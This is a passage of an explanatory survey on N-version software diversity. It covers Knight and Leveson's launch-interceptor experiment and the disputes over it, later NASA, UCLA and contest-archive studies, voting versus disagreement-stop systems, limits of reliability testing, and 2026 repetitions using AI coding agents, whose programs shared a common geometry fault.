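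Because students at the same university might have picked up the same habits, Knight and Leveson counted the joint failures for each of the 162 pairs with one program from Virginia and one from Irvine. How well two programs protected against each other's failures depended heavily on which two were paired. Thirty-six pairs failed together at least once, and the other 126 never did. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, though chance would have produced about 0.3 joint failures. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and two of the Irvine programs also failed on all 71. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as a Virginia program.

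### The test of independence

To test independence formally, Knight and Leveson assumed that program i fails on each random input with a fixed probability pᵢ, whatever the other programs do. The probability that none of the N programs fails is then:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

The probability that exactly one fails is:

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p_N/(1 − p_N)]

The rest is the probability that two or more fail, P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n inputs, the number K of joint failures follows a binomial distribution, which is close to a normal distribution when n is large. The test statistic measures how many standard deviations K lies from its expected value:

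z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more))

With n = 1,000,000 and K = 1,255, z was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject the model at the 99 percent confidence level. Because the inputs were random, independence was the model's only doubtful assumption, and Knight and Leveson rejected it.

The z value measures how certain the dependence is, not how much it matters. With a million inputs, about 26 extra joint failures would have been enough to reject independence, and an excess that small would hardly have affected a vote. The size of the problem has to be judged from the failure counts. The test also does not explain why the programs failed together. Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are harder than others, predicts this result even if the students never communicated.

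Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence was wrong for this problem, and wrote that the result might or might not extend to others. They added that N-version programming could still work, perhaps with more versions than would be needed if failures were independent. But they advised waiting for more evidence before using it in systems where a failure could kill people.

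They also discussed how well a student exercise of this size represented real software. The programs ran from 327 to 1,004 lines, much shorter than most control software, but they argued that few projects could afford to duplicate more than their most critical functions. Each random input stood for an unusual event, since most radar scans repeat the one before. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

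### Mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, which they called surprisingly high.

The faults found in only one program tended to be slips. One student wrote a function that, on one path, never set its return value, so it returned whatever was already in that part of memory. This caused 607 failures. Another student typed the wrong array index, so the program used the y-coordinate of the wrong point, which caused 1,297 failures.

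The shared faults were subtler. In one, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but the students' programs compared numbers to only six significant digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine barely changes with the angle. Angles of 3.1409 and 3.1416 radians differ at that precision, but their cosines both round to −1.00000. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

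The other fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the three are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because the surrounding code differed, this omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, but the first program failed every time the second did.

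Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification. They suggested two possible reasons why so many of the remaining faults were shared. Some parts of the problem may be hard for everybody. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Alternatively, compilers and tests may catch random slips more easily than common misconceptions.

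Other experiments found more problems with the specification. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a reactor-protection experiment at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe. The specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a simple reactor protection program. When researchers ran the finished versions against each other, every fault they found came from a gap or ambiguity in the requirements. The programming language had little influence on how often versions shared faults.

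### Why different faults can cause the same failure

Some of the launch interceptor programs failed on the same inputs even though their programmers had made different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced each version's failures to specific faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In other cases, apparently unrelated errors produced correlated failures because certain special-case inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the solution. Three points in a line, for example, are a special case for any calculation involving an angle or a triangle. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes in the development environment would probably do little to reduce such failures.

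The pattern puzzled Knight and Leveson at first. They later explained it by what each program computes along the path a given input takes through the code, rather than by the faulty line itself.

A list of 15 radar points has 30 coordinates, so it can be treated as one point in a 30-dimensional space. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes how Paul Ammann and Knight mapped the regions of this space where a faulty program fails. They fixed all but two of the coordinates, varied those two on a fine grid, and marked where the output was wrong. The failures formed patches with no correct answers inside them. The patches varied greatly in size. One could be drawn with grid steps of 0.2, while another needed steps of 0.000001. Two programs fail together wherever their patches overlap, even if different faults created them.

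Bishop describes another mechanism, error masking, which he and a colleague discovered while following up the PODS project. Suppose a program outputs "true" if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition then stays hidden unless all the others are false, which happens with probability P₀. If two versions make internal mistakes independently, at rates a and b, they fail visibly at rates aP₀ and bP₀. Independence therefore predicts joint failures at rate abP₀². But the same inputs expose both mistakes, so the versions actually fail together at rate abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times as often. If P₀ is 5 percent, joint failures are 20 times as frequent as predicted.

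The launch interceptor problem has many calculations of this kind. Most of its conditions hold if at least one set of points passes some test, so misjudging one set matters only when no other set passes. Bishop estimates that masking could multiply joint failures by 10 to 100 and calls the problem something of a worst case. An average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. That is about 36 times the rate expected under independence, which is within Bishop's range. Masking could therefore explain much of the dependence they found, but mistakes that the students demonstrably shared must explain part of it.

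Masking is common in software, because any choice between alternatives or maximum of several values can hide a mistake. But the PODS follow-up also found pairs of faults that coincided less often than chance predicts. In these pairs, a fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1 and a fault in the other could only produce a wrong 0. The first program could therefore fail only when the correct answer was 0, and the second only when it was 1, so they never failed together.

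### The dispute with Avizienis and his colleagues

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the experiment as a test of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson replied publicly in 1990, after nearly five years of criticism.

Much of the dispute was about what counted as N-version programming. To Avizienis, it was a disciplined process with rules for isolating the teams, a protocol for communicating with them and standards for their work. Knight and Leveson had given a class assignment to individual students and required no particular development method. A second programmer on each team, or a compulsory design review, might well have caught the missing 180-degree case before the program was added to the voting set. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance.

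Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published method. Avizienis's papers of 1977 and 1985 defined N-version programming as writing N versions independently, and the UCLA experiments of Liming Chen and of Kelly had followed that definition. The stricter process came from a UCLA study done three years after Knight and Leveson's experiment. They also pointed out that nobody had run a controlled comparison of the two processes on the same application to see whether the stricter one reduced correlated failures. Without one, the claim that a better process would have changed their result was only a conjecture.

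Critics also thought that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software that people's lives depend on. If normal industrial testing would have removed most of the shared faults, the experiment is weak evidence about finished systems. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs. The 200 inputs only checked that each program was fit for the experiment, and few programs failed them. They cited a study of eight versions of another program, in which Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures. One possible reason is that testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

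UCLA's study produced six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found 11 more afterwards. Each group included one pair of identical faults. Knight and Leveson noted that identical faults therefore made up a larger share of those that had survived testing, though two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

Lyu and Avizienis also considered the problem too small to leave room for diversity. Its specification was 6 pages long, against 64 for the six-language study, and one student had solved it in 327 lines. If there is only one natural way to write a program, separate teams will almost certainly write it that way. Knight and Leveson responded that their specification was short because they had deliberately left out anything about method. UCLA's longer document prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. To use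 cross-check points and repair failed versions, UCLA's programs had to compute the same intermediate results and keep matching variables. Avizienis and his colleagues had reported that part of the program was overspecified. Their scheme made repairs easier but reduced diversity somewhat.

The critics contrasted UCLA's enforced rules against communication between programmers with Virginia and Irvine, which they said required no isolation protocol. Knight and Leveson said that their rules were in effect the same, since students submitted questions in writing and could not discuss the work. The two groups were also 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. Every correlated failure Knight and Leveson analyzed involved programs from both universities, so leaks within one classroom can't explain them.

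The critics had also pointed out that UCLA paid its programmers, who worked in pairs for 12 weeks in the summer, while Knight and Leveson's students worked alone during term. Knight and Leveson saw no reason why pay or season would change which mistakes people made. They agreed that professionals might produce different results, but not that they would necessarily produce fewer coincident failures. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program's faults correlated with those of a Virginia student with none.

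Joseph objected to the way Knight and Leveson counted failures. They treated the system as failed whenever a majority of versions failed, whereas he counted only cases in which the wrong outputs matched. They replied that a program that produces no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, as Kelly had suggested, and got the same figures. Each result is either true or false, so two versions that are wrong about the same result must give the same wrong answer.

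### The results from UCLA

The critics' most direct argument was that their own experiments had produced different results. Identical faults were rare in the six-language study, and Kelly cited it as evidence that independence can hold if teams follow best practice.

Knight and Leveson found no sign that the study had tested independence. Its published papers counted faults but reported no failure rates, and programs that rarely contain identical faults can still often fail together. The UCLA experiments that reported failure rates had much less reliable programs. In Chen's study of seven versions, three-version systems failed on 10 percent of 32 inputs. In Kelly's study of 18 versions, single programs failed on 27 percent of 100 inputs and three-version systems on 20 percent. Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly might have deliberately picked difficult inputs, which would make the comparison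 unfair.

The six-language study used only 1,000 test inputs after development. If its six versions had been as reliable and as correlated as Knight and Leveson's, any two would have failed together on fewer than 200 inputs in a million. A run of 1,000 inputs would show a joint failure less than one time in five. So even if the tests had shown no joint failures, they could not have distinguished independent failures from the correlation found in 1986.

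The critics' claim about process has better support. Bishop reports that the only common faults in the six-language study came from procedural mistakes: illegible text and a team that did not act on a change to the specification. Lyu and Yu-Tao He corrected these weaknesses in a later flight-control experiment with the aerospace company Rockwell. Bishop found only two similar faults among the 12 versions he analyzed, each present in no more than two of them. Seven of the 12 were fault-free after a first round of acceptance tests and 11 after a second. Because this experiment used much heavier testing and a different application, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the N-version process itself, but it does show that careful teams can produce versions with few faults in common. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*,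 still described reliability and fault correlation as debatable topics in the research community.

### The NASA experiment

NASA's Langley Research Center led a larger experiment at four universities: Virginia, Illinois, North Carolina State and the University of California, Santa Barbara. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991) reports that 60 programmers developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program. The research team included Knight and Kelly, who were on opposite sides of the dispute. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method was closely related to that of UCLA's six-language study, and the versions again did not fail independently over 921,000 test inputs.

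The program computes an aircraft's acceleration from several sensors, after deciding which have failed. Most of its work is arithmetic, which leaves little scope for error masking. Bishop reports that the NASA versions still shared many near-identical faults, mostly because the programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem itself. One fault appeared in 5 of the 20 versions. If masking had been the main cause of the dependence in 1986, the NASA versions should have come much closer to failing independently. Teams asked an average of 150 questions about the specification, compared with 11 in Lyu and He's experiment.

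Two dissimilar faults also produced many coincident failures. Both were in the part of the program that identifies faulty sensors, and a change in a sensor's status triggered both. Each faulty version then used too many or too few sensors and disagreed with the reference program.

### How much three versions gained over one

Voting improved average reliability in both large experiments, though by less than independence would predict:

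| Experiment | One version fails | Three versions voting fail | Three voting, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.000001 |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | at most about 0.0001 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. An average single program failed on 702 inputs in a million, while the vote of an average group of three was wrong on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on about 1. The vote of an average group of five was wrong on about 10 inputs in a million, compared with about 2 in a billion if the programs had failed independently.

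Voting among three programs worked very well by one measure, achieving about 95 percent of the reduction in failures expected if the programs failed independently. But an engineer who had assumed independence would have seen about 34 times as many failures as planned for. US aviation regulators require failures of critical aircraft systems to be extremely improbable, which engineers interpret as no more than one in a billion per flight hour or per landing. An average group of three programs, or even five, would have fallen far short of that standard.

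The NASA figures in the table imply that voting cut failures by a factor of about 30, but Bishop gives a factor of only 4. He cites the 1991 journal article, whereas Knight and Leveson cited an earlier technical report, and neither gives a calculation that reconciles the two figures. If the factor is 30, three versions fail roughly twice as often as independent ones would, compared with about 14 times as often if it is 4.

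Both factors are averages over groups that differed widely. Depending on the operating mode, between 60 and 80 percent of NASA's three-version groups masked every failure, while about 10 percent of the groups reduced failures by a fifth or less. In Lyu and He's experiment, an average group of three reduced failures about 13-fold after the first round of acceptance tests, or about 58-fold if the voting system also corrected versions that had made errors.

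Bishop treats the same results as a gamble on getting fault-free programs. If each version has a probability p of being free of faults, three versions contain a fault-free majority with probability p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so three versions are no better a bet than one. At p = 0.9 the risk is about 3 times lower with three versions, and at p = 0.99 it is about 30 times lower. Only 6 of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs (22 percent) never failed, which gives a group of three a 12.6 percent chance of a fault-free majority. This assumes the worst case, in which all the faulty versions share the same faults. Bishop estimates that the chance rises to about 94 percent after accounting for the fact that no fault appeared in more than 4 of the 27 programs.

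On Bishop's account, voting is most dependable when each version is already unlikely to contain a design fault. A project could instead spend the money for the extra versions on testing or mathematically verifying a single program. According to Knight and Leveson, Shimeall and Leveson's university experiment was the only attempt by 1990 to compare N-version programming with such alternatives.

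## Program archives and systems in service

The university experiments compared at most a few dozen versions of one program, enough to reject the hypothesis that versions fail independently but too few to show how the benefit of a second version depends on the task or on how reliable the versions already are. Programming contests provide much larger samples. The Online Judge, a website set up by Miguel Revilla at the University of Valladolid, posts problems, accepts programs from anybody and checks each one automatically. By May 2004 it had collected about 2.5 million programs for some 1,500 problems. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) used 89,402 of them, written for 60 problems, to measure how much pairing two programs reduces failures.

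### Pairing programs from a contest

The researchers first studied one problem in detail. A chain starts from a whole number, which is halved if it is even or tripled and increased by one if it is odd, and this repeats until the result is 1. A program receives two numbers, i and j, and must report the length of the longest chain that starts from any number between them. The researchers ran each program on all 2,500 pairs of numbers from 1 to 50. For the pairing analysis they kept only each author's first attempt, because later attempts by the same author tend to repeat earlier faults. That left 13,575 programs, of which about 41 percent were right on every input.

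The most common fault, in about a third of the first attempts, was to ignore cases where i is larger than j, which made programs fail on nearly half the inputs. The specification did not mention these cases. As in the earlier experiments, a gap in the specification led many programmers to make the same mistake.

The researchers then computed how often a randomly chosen program fails and how often two randomly chosen programs fail on the same input. The ratio of the two rates is the gain from pairing. To see how the gain changes as programs improve, they removed the least reliable programs step by step and recalculated it each time. They repeated the procedure on the other 60 problems and averaged the results:

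| Average failure rate of one program | Measured gain from pairing | Gain if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 19 | 10 to 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 68 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 135 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The published text misprints the range in the top row, but the intended range is clear from the order of the figures. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. As the programs became more reliable, the gain levelled off at around 100, whereas it would have kept growing if they had failed independently. A gain of 100 means a beta-factor (the chance that the second program fails where the first has) of about 0.01, well below Littlewood's figures for real equipment.

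The gain levels off because the remaining failures are concentrated on fewer inputs. In the chain problem, the faulty programs with the lowest failure rates mishandled the number 1, whose chain has only one member, so they all failed when i and j were both 1. In the least reliable group of programs, most faults were in handling the order of i and j. In the middle group most were at the ends of loops, and in the most reliable group most were in calculation. The difficulty function therefore depends on how much debugging the programs have had, as well as on the problem and the programmers.

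The results behind the averages vary widely between problems. One problem asks for the last non-zero digit of a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to a given number. The most reliable of the faulty programs all failed on the input 9,375, so pairing them did not improve reliability. The contest's checker accepted two different answers for that input, so van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, had to write a separate program to find out which was right.

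In Knight and Leveson's experiment, pairing programs improved reliability by a factor of about 54. The average gain in the archive at that level of reliability is more than twice as high. Error masking, which was unusually strong in the launch interceptor problem, may explain part of the difference.

Contest programs run from a few dozen to a few hundred lines, and students probably wrote most of them. Van der Meulen found some copying, mainly by people who submitted a correct solution under a second name. Copies of correct programs make the collection look slightly more reliable without adding shared failures. The number of test inputs is a more serious limitation. With 2,500 inputs, a program that fails any of them has a measured failure rate of at least 4 in 10,000, so a group averaging 1 in 10,000 must consist mostly of programs with no detected fault. Another limitation is that removing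 bad programs from a collection is not the same as improving them, as a real project would.

### Different programming languages

The archive also allowed a test of forced diversity, because programmers could choose between C, C++ and Pascal. In the chain problem, Pascal programmers rarely made mistakes in setting loop limits. Pascal's loop statement takes only a first and a last value, while C and C++ programmers must write the stopping condition and the step, and they got these wrong in many ways. When the programs were moderately reliable, pairs that combined Pascal with C or C++ did better than pairs in one language.

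Across the other 60 problems, mixing languages brought only a small benefit. Van der Meulen and Revilla compared each combination with what they would expect from dividing the same programs into groups at random. Pairing C with Pascal gained 13 percent more than random pairs, C++ with Pascal 7 percent, and C with C++ 2 percent. Pairs written in a single language did 3 to 5 percent worse than random ones. These differences are tiny compared with the factor of around 100 gained by having a second programmer. C and Pascal are fairly similar, however, and a more distant pair might have gained more. The small gain suggests that the difficulty in most of these problems came from the problem itself, not the language.

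### Several versions or one good one

Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalysed Knight and Leveson's data to decide whether a project should spend its money on several versions or on one. The answer depends on whether voting among ordinary versions reduces failures more than the best development methods can improve a single version. In that experiment, an average group of three voting versions failed about 19 times less often than an average single version, so one program would need to be about 19 times better than average to match it. In the abstract of the published article, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, Hatton concluded that diverse channels running in parallel are significantly better than even the state of the art at the time, especially where failures are expensive, and that they are cost-effective in the long run.

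How much a 19-fold cut in the failure rate is worth depends on how reliable the program already is. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) uses data from an earlier NASA study of six programs, in which testers removed faults one at a time and measured the failure rate after each repair. In one program the rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 11, then to 0.26, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.08 percent. The fitted trend is a fourfold drop per fault removed. A fault that causes failure on 1 input in 10,000 takes about 10,000 random inputs to find, so each repair needs about four times as much testing as the one before. On this reasoning, cutting the failure rate 19-fold takes about 19 times as much testing. If the program has barely been debugged, the money is better spent on testing one version, but if it has already had months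 of testing, two more versions may cost less.

Hatton's conclusion rests on several assumptions:

- The gain measured on student programs must carry over to professional ones. The archive supports this in part, since the average gain from pairing did not shrink as programs improved.
- All the versions must follow a correct specification.
- The extra money must buy less than a 19-fold improvement if the project spends it on reviews, mathematical proof or testing of one version.

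The project must also get a set of versions about as good as the average one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agreed that experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average". But a manager gets only one set of versions, and the archive's results show how much a set can differ from the average.

### Commercial products

Van der Meulen describes two comparisons of commercial programs, where the objection that students wrote the software doesn't apply. In one, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts spent four years studying nine packages that process seismic data, which geologists use to map underground rock. The vendors had written the packages separately in the same language, and the researchers ran them all on the same data with the same settings. After a normal sequence of processing steps, the results differed in the first or second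 decimal place because of software errors. The disagreements were not random. In a vote among these packages, often no two results would match closely.

Ilir Gashi compared bug reports for four database products: PostgreSQL, Interbase, Microsoft SQL Server and Oracle. Very few of the bugs affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. Many bugs made the database return wrong results without crashing, which an operator might not notice but a comparison with another product would reveal. This is encouraging for diversity, but users report only the failures they notice, and users comparing the products would see no discrepancy if all four made the same mistake. Bug reports also don't record how often each bug occurs in use, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

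### Systems that stop when versions disagree

Aircraft and railway engineers used diverse software before the university experiments settled how well it worked. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper describes two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that give extra lift for take-off and landing. If the programs' outputs differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the system disconnects, and pilots have backup procedures for flying and landing without it. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

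Both systems stop when their programs disagree, without trying to work out which program is right. Detecting an error this way requires much less diversity than outvoting it, because two versions only have to avoid giving the same wrong answer, whereas masking an error requires at least two of three versions to be correct. The international standard IEC 61508, which van der Meulen quotes, makes the same distinction. If a system has a safe state, designers can require full agreement and typically need only two versions. Otherwise, they must use majority voting or another way of choosing a value, such as taking the middle one.

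Knight and Leveson's averages show the size of the difference. The table assumes that the job has a safe state and counts inputs per million:

| Arrangement | Wrong results | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 0 |
| Two programs that stop on disagreement | at most 13 | at least 1,378 |
| Three programs that vote | 37 | 0 |

A pair of programs that stops when its outputs disagree lets through about a third as many wrong results as a majority vote among three, and it requires one fewer program. But the pair stops whenever either program fails alone, which happens about twice as often as a single program fails. Bishop finds the same advantage when counting faults instead of failures. If each version has a 90 percent chance of being free of faults, at least two of three versions will be fault-free 97 percent of the time, while at least one of two will be fault-free 99 percent of the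 time.

An aircraft's main flight controls have no safe state in the air. Bishop describes how Airbus handled this with several pairs of computers. In each pair, one computer monitors another that runs different software. If the two disagree by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over, so the aircraft keeps flying without a vote. The pairs may still shut down one after another if an unusual flight condition is hard for all the programs. Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors use two diverse computer systems whose outputs are not compared. Each triggers a separate shutdown mechanism, so either can stop the reactor alone.

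Two correct programs may make different choices, which makes their outputs hard to compare. When two trains approach a junction, a signalling program can hold either one, and if two programs choose differently, the system will detect a fault where there is none. Designers can add a cross-check point before each such decision, though this somewhat reduces diversity. Bishop notes that most industrial uses of diversity were in applications that largely avoid the problem, such as Ericsson's railway interlocking system, which works with on-or-off values, and controllers that continually correct themselves from new sensor readings.

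### What service records leave out

Some critical software has rarely failed in service. Littlewood and colleagues cite an estimate of 4 failures per 100 million hours for potentially safety-related functions in one group of control and monitoring systems. An analysis of US aviation records put the failure rate of some aircraft software between 1 per million hours and 1 per 100 million hours. That range covers systems whose failures had led regulators to issue safety orders, and the estimates for systems with no such failures were much lower. Companies rarely publish such data, and the figures do not separate the effects of diversity from those of careful development and testing.

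Records from a system that compares two programs have a more basic gap, because the system logs an event only when the programs disagree. When both produce the same wrong output, the log shows normal operation. For the pair in the table above, the log would contain at least 1,378 stops per million inputs and none of the wrong results that passed through. People learn of such an error only if it has visible consequences. If two signalling programs both wrongly clear a signal when no train is near, nobody may ever know. A long record without accidents is evidence that dangerous shared failures are rare in the conditions the system has met, but it does not show that the versions fail independently, and it becomes available only after years of use.

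### Why testing cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that no feasible amount of testing before a system enters service can show that its versions will fail independently at the reliability that life-critical systems require. They first considered direct testing. If the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so one copy of the system would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

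Independence appears to offer a way round this. If three versions run once a second, each fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs, or about once in 100 million hours. Testers can measure a failure rate of one in a million within weeks. They could then calculate the vote's much lower failure rate by multiplication, without having to observe it.

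Testers can't multiply the versions' individual failure rates unless they know the versions fail independently. Otherwise, the individual rates show only that the voted system's probability of failing in an hour is between zero and about 1 in 100. To narrow the range, testers must measure how often each pair of versions fails together. A pair can't fail together more often than the voted system fails, so in a system that meets the requirement, joint failures must be at least as rare as the requirement demands. Measuring rates that low takes as long as testing the whole system, so the original problem remains. Butler and Finelli allowed that somebody might find a formula that uses only quantities testers can measure, but they saw little hope of it because programming mistakes come from human reasoning and follow no known physical law.

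Their example shows how a long test can mislead. In it, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would have about a 92 percent chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and calculate that the vote fails about 3 times in 10 billion hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher. The example is plausible because the contest archive later showed that reliable programs fail together about 100 times less often than a single version fails.

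The argument also limits what experiments can show. Researchers need to observe joint failures, so they can only use programs that fail fairly often. They can show that an assumption of independence is wrong, as Knight and Leveson did, or that it holds for unreliable programs, but they cannot confirm it for programs that almost never fail. In Butler and Finelli's words, "negative results are possible, but never positive results". Fitting a curve to the contest data and extending it to one failure in a billion hours would be open to the same objection.

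When a system's reliability target is less strict, testers can check it directly without knowing whether the system's versions fail independently. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain acts only when the reactor enters a potentially dangerous state. According to Littlewood and colleagues, its original target was one failure in 10,000 demands, and the regulator later accepted one in 1,000. About 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support the stricter figure with 95 percent confidence, and about 3,000 would support the looser one. The test treats the system as a single unit, so it counts shared failures too, provided that the simulated demands resemble real ones and the testers know the correct response to each.

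## The same experiments with AI coding agents

In the summer of 2026, two research groups repeated the test of failure independence with AI-written programs. One gave the 1986 launch interceptor specification to coding agents, which are language models run inside a supporting program, called a harness, that lets them read files, run code and correct their own mistakes. The other asked language models to solve 224 programming contest problems. Both groups found that programs from different models fail on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, but they disagreed about whether voting is worthwhile.

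### Variants of an existing program

Earlier work with language models addressed a narrower kind of failure. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) used them to guard against bugs in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Such a bug can turn correct source code into a faulty program, but the same calculation written differently may not trigger it.

Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write ten C variants and ten Go variants of each of 30 short C functions from six open-source projects. Of the 600 variants, 455 passed the projects' own tests. A formal checker then tried to prove that each variant gives the same output as the original on every possible input. It confirmed only about 170, though the paper's counts are inconsistent and one total is 234. For the rest, the checker either found an input that gave a different result or ran out of time or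 memory. One variant, for example, failed on a pair of large numbers that the tests had not tried.

The tool combines the confirmed variants into one function, which stops the program unless all the variants agree. The tool protected code against real bugs in Clang, a widely used compiler. This does not test independence as the 1986 experiment did, because every accepted variant behaves exactly like the original function, including any mistake in it.

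### The launch interceptor problem again

In June 2026 Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus published *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, which follows Knight and Leveson's procedure closely. They ran 23 models across five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each combination for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Each agent received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples, the function that compares numbers to six digits, and a short note on the required format. The prompt suggested no algorithm.

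As in 1986, a program had to be right on 200 random inputs before it could enter the experiment. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed, 12 never produced the required program, 5 crashed immediately and 4 gave a wrong result. All six Cursor programs passed, compared with about half of those from Gemini and OpenCode. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on the same one million random inputs and checked all 241 results for each input against their own reference program.

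The table sets their results beside those of the students in 1986. The voting figures are averages over all possible groups of three.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | 126 | 115 |
| Failures per million inputs, one program | 702 | 387 |
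| Failures per million inputs, three voting | 37 | 131 |
| The same, expected under independence | 1 | 0.3 |

The last figure for the agents comes from dividing the 115 expected joint failures by the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, which gives about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, and its vote fails when any two of its programs fail together.

An average agent program failed about half as often as an average student program. But a vote among three agent programs failed more than three times as often as a vote among three student programs, because the agents' failures overlapped more. The Shape of Code suggests that the 1986 error rate was high because the programmers were students, since later studies with human programmers found much lower rates.

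One unreliable program makes the excess of joint failures, 429 observed against 115 expected, look milder than the tenfold excess in 1986. It failed on 10,469 inputs, 56 percent of all the failures recorded. A program that unreliable would often fail alongside others by chance, and leaving it out lowers the expected number of joint failures from 115 to about 30. The excess was also far larger within each language. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 24 among the Python programs, 5 among the Rust programs and 3 among the Pascal programs, but each group had 419.

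### One mistake in eighteen programs

Most of the failures came from 2 of the 15 conditions that the program must test. Condition 9 is met if some three points, a set number of places apart in the list, cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 also requires that some three points with the same spacing fit inside a second circle.

A correct program must find the smallest circle that contains the three points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees. Otherwise the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle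 will report that they don't.

Condition 9 holds if at least one set of three points fails to fit, so the error masking that Bishop described may explain why such a common mistake affected so few inputs.

In effect, one mistake in geometry determined the reliability of the vote, and the published counts can be used to estimate how common it was. All the joint failures in the experiment fell on 429 inputs, and at least two Rust programs failed on 419 of these. The Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, so those 419 failures must come from these conditions. No group of three voting programs failed on more than 419 inputs. The figures fit if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Then 31.3 percent of all groups of three would contain at least two of the 18, and 31.3 percent of 419 is 131, which matches the measured average number of failures.

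Using different harnesses or languages did little to prevent the shared mistake. Among programs that failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different harnesses failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of the 52 pairs from the same harness and 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages. Codex was the exception, because none of its 11 admitted programs ever failed.

The abstract attributes many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous", but the researchers' analysis of individual faults identifies only one real ambiguity, which concerns angles. A program can compare the angle inside a corner with 180 degrees minus a margin, or the angle outside it with 180 degrees plus the margin. As with the cosines that misled several students in 1986, the two tests can give different answers when a program compares numbers to only six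 digits. This ambiguity can explain very few of the joint failures, because only about 10 of the 429 lie outside the 419.

The circumcircle mistake is an error in geometry, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer. The paper also describes most of the remaining faults as implementation errors, such as a wrong formula for a radius, a distance measured to a line segment instead of the whole line, and missing checks on whether a condition applies. Rewriting ambiguous sentences would therefore not have removed the main cause of joint failure. Telling every agent how to find the smallest circle would have removed it, but it would also have narrowed the range of programs they wrote.

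### What the vote gained

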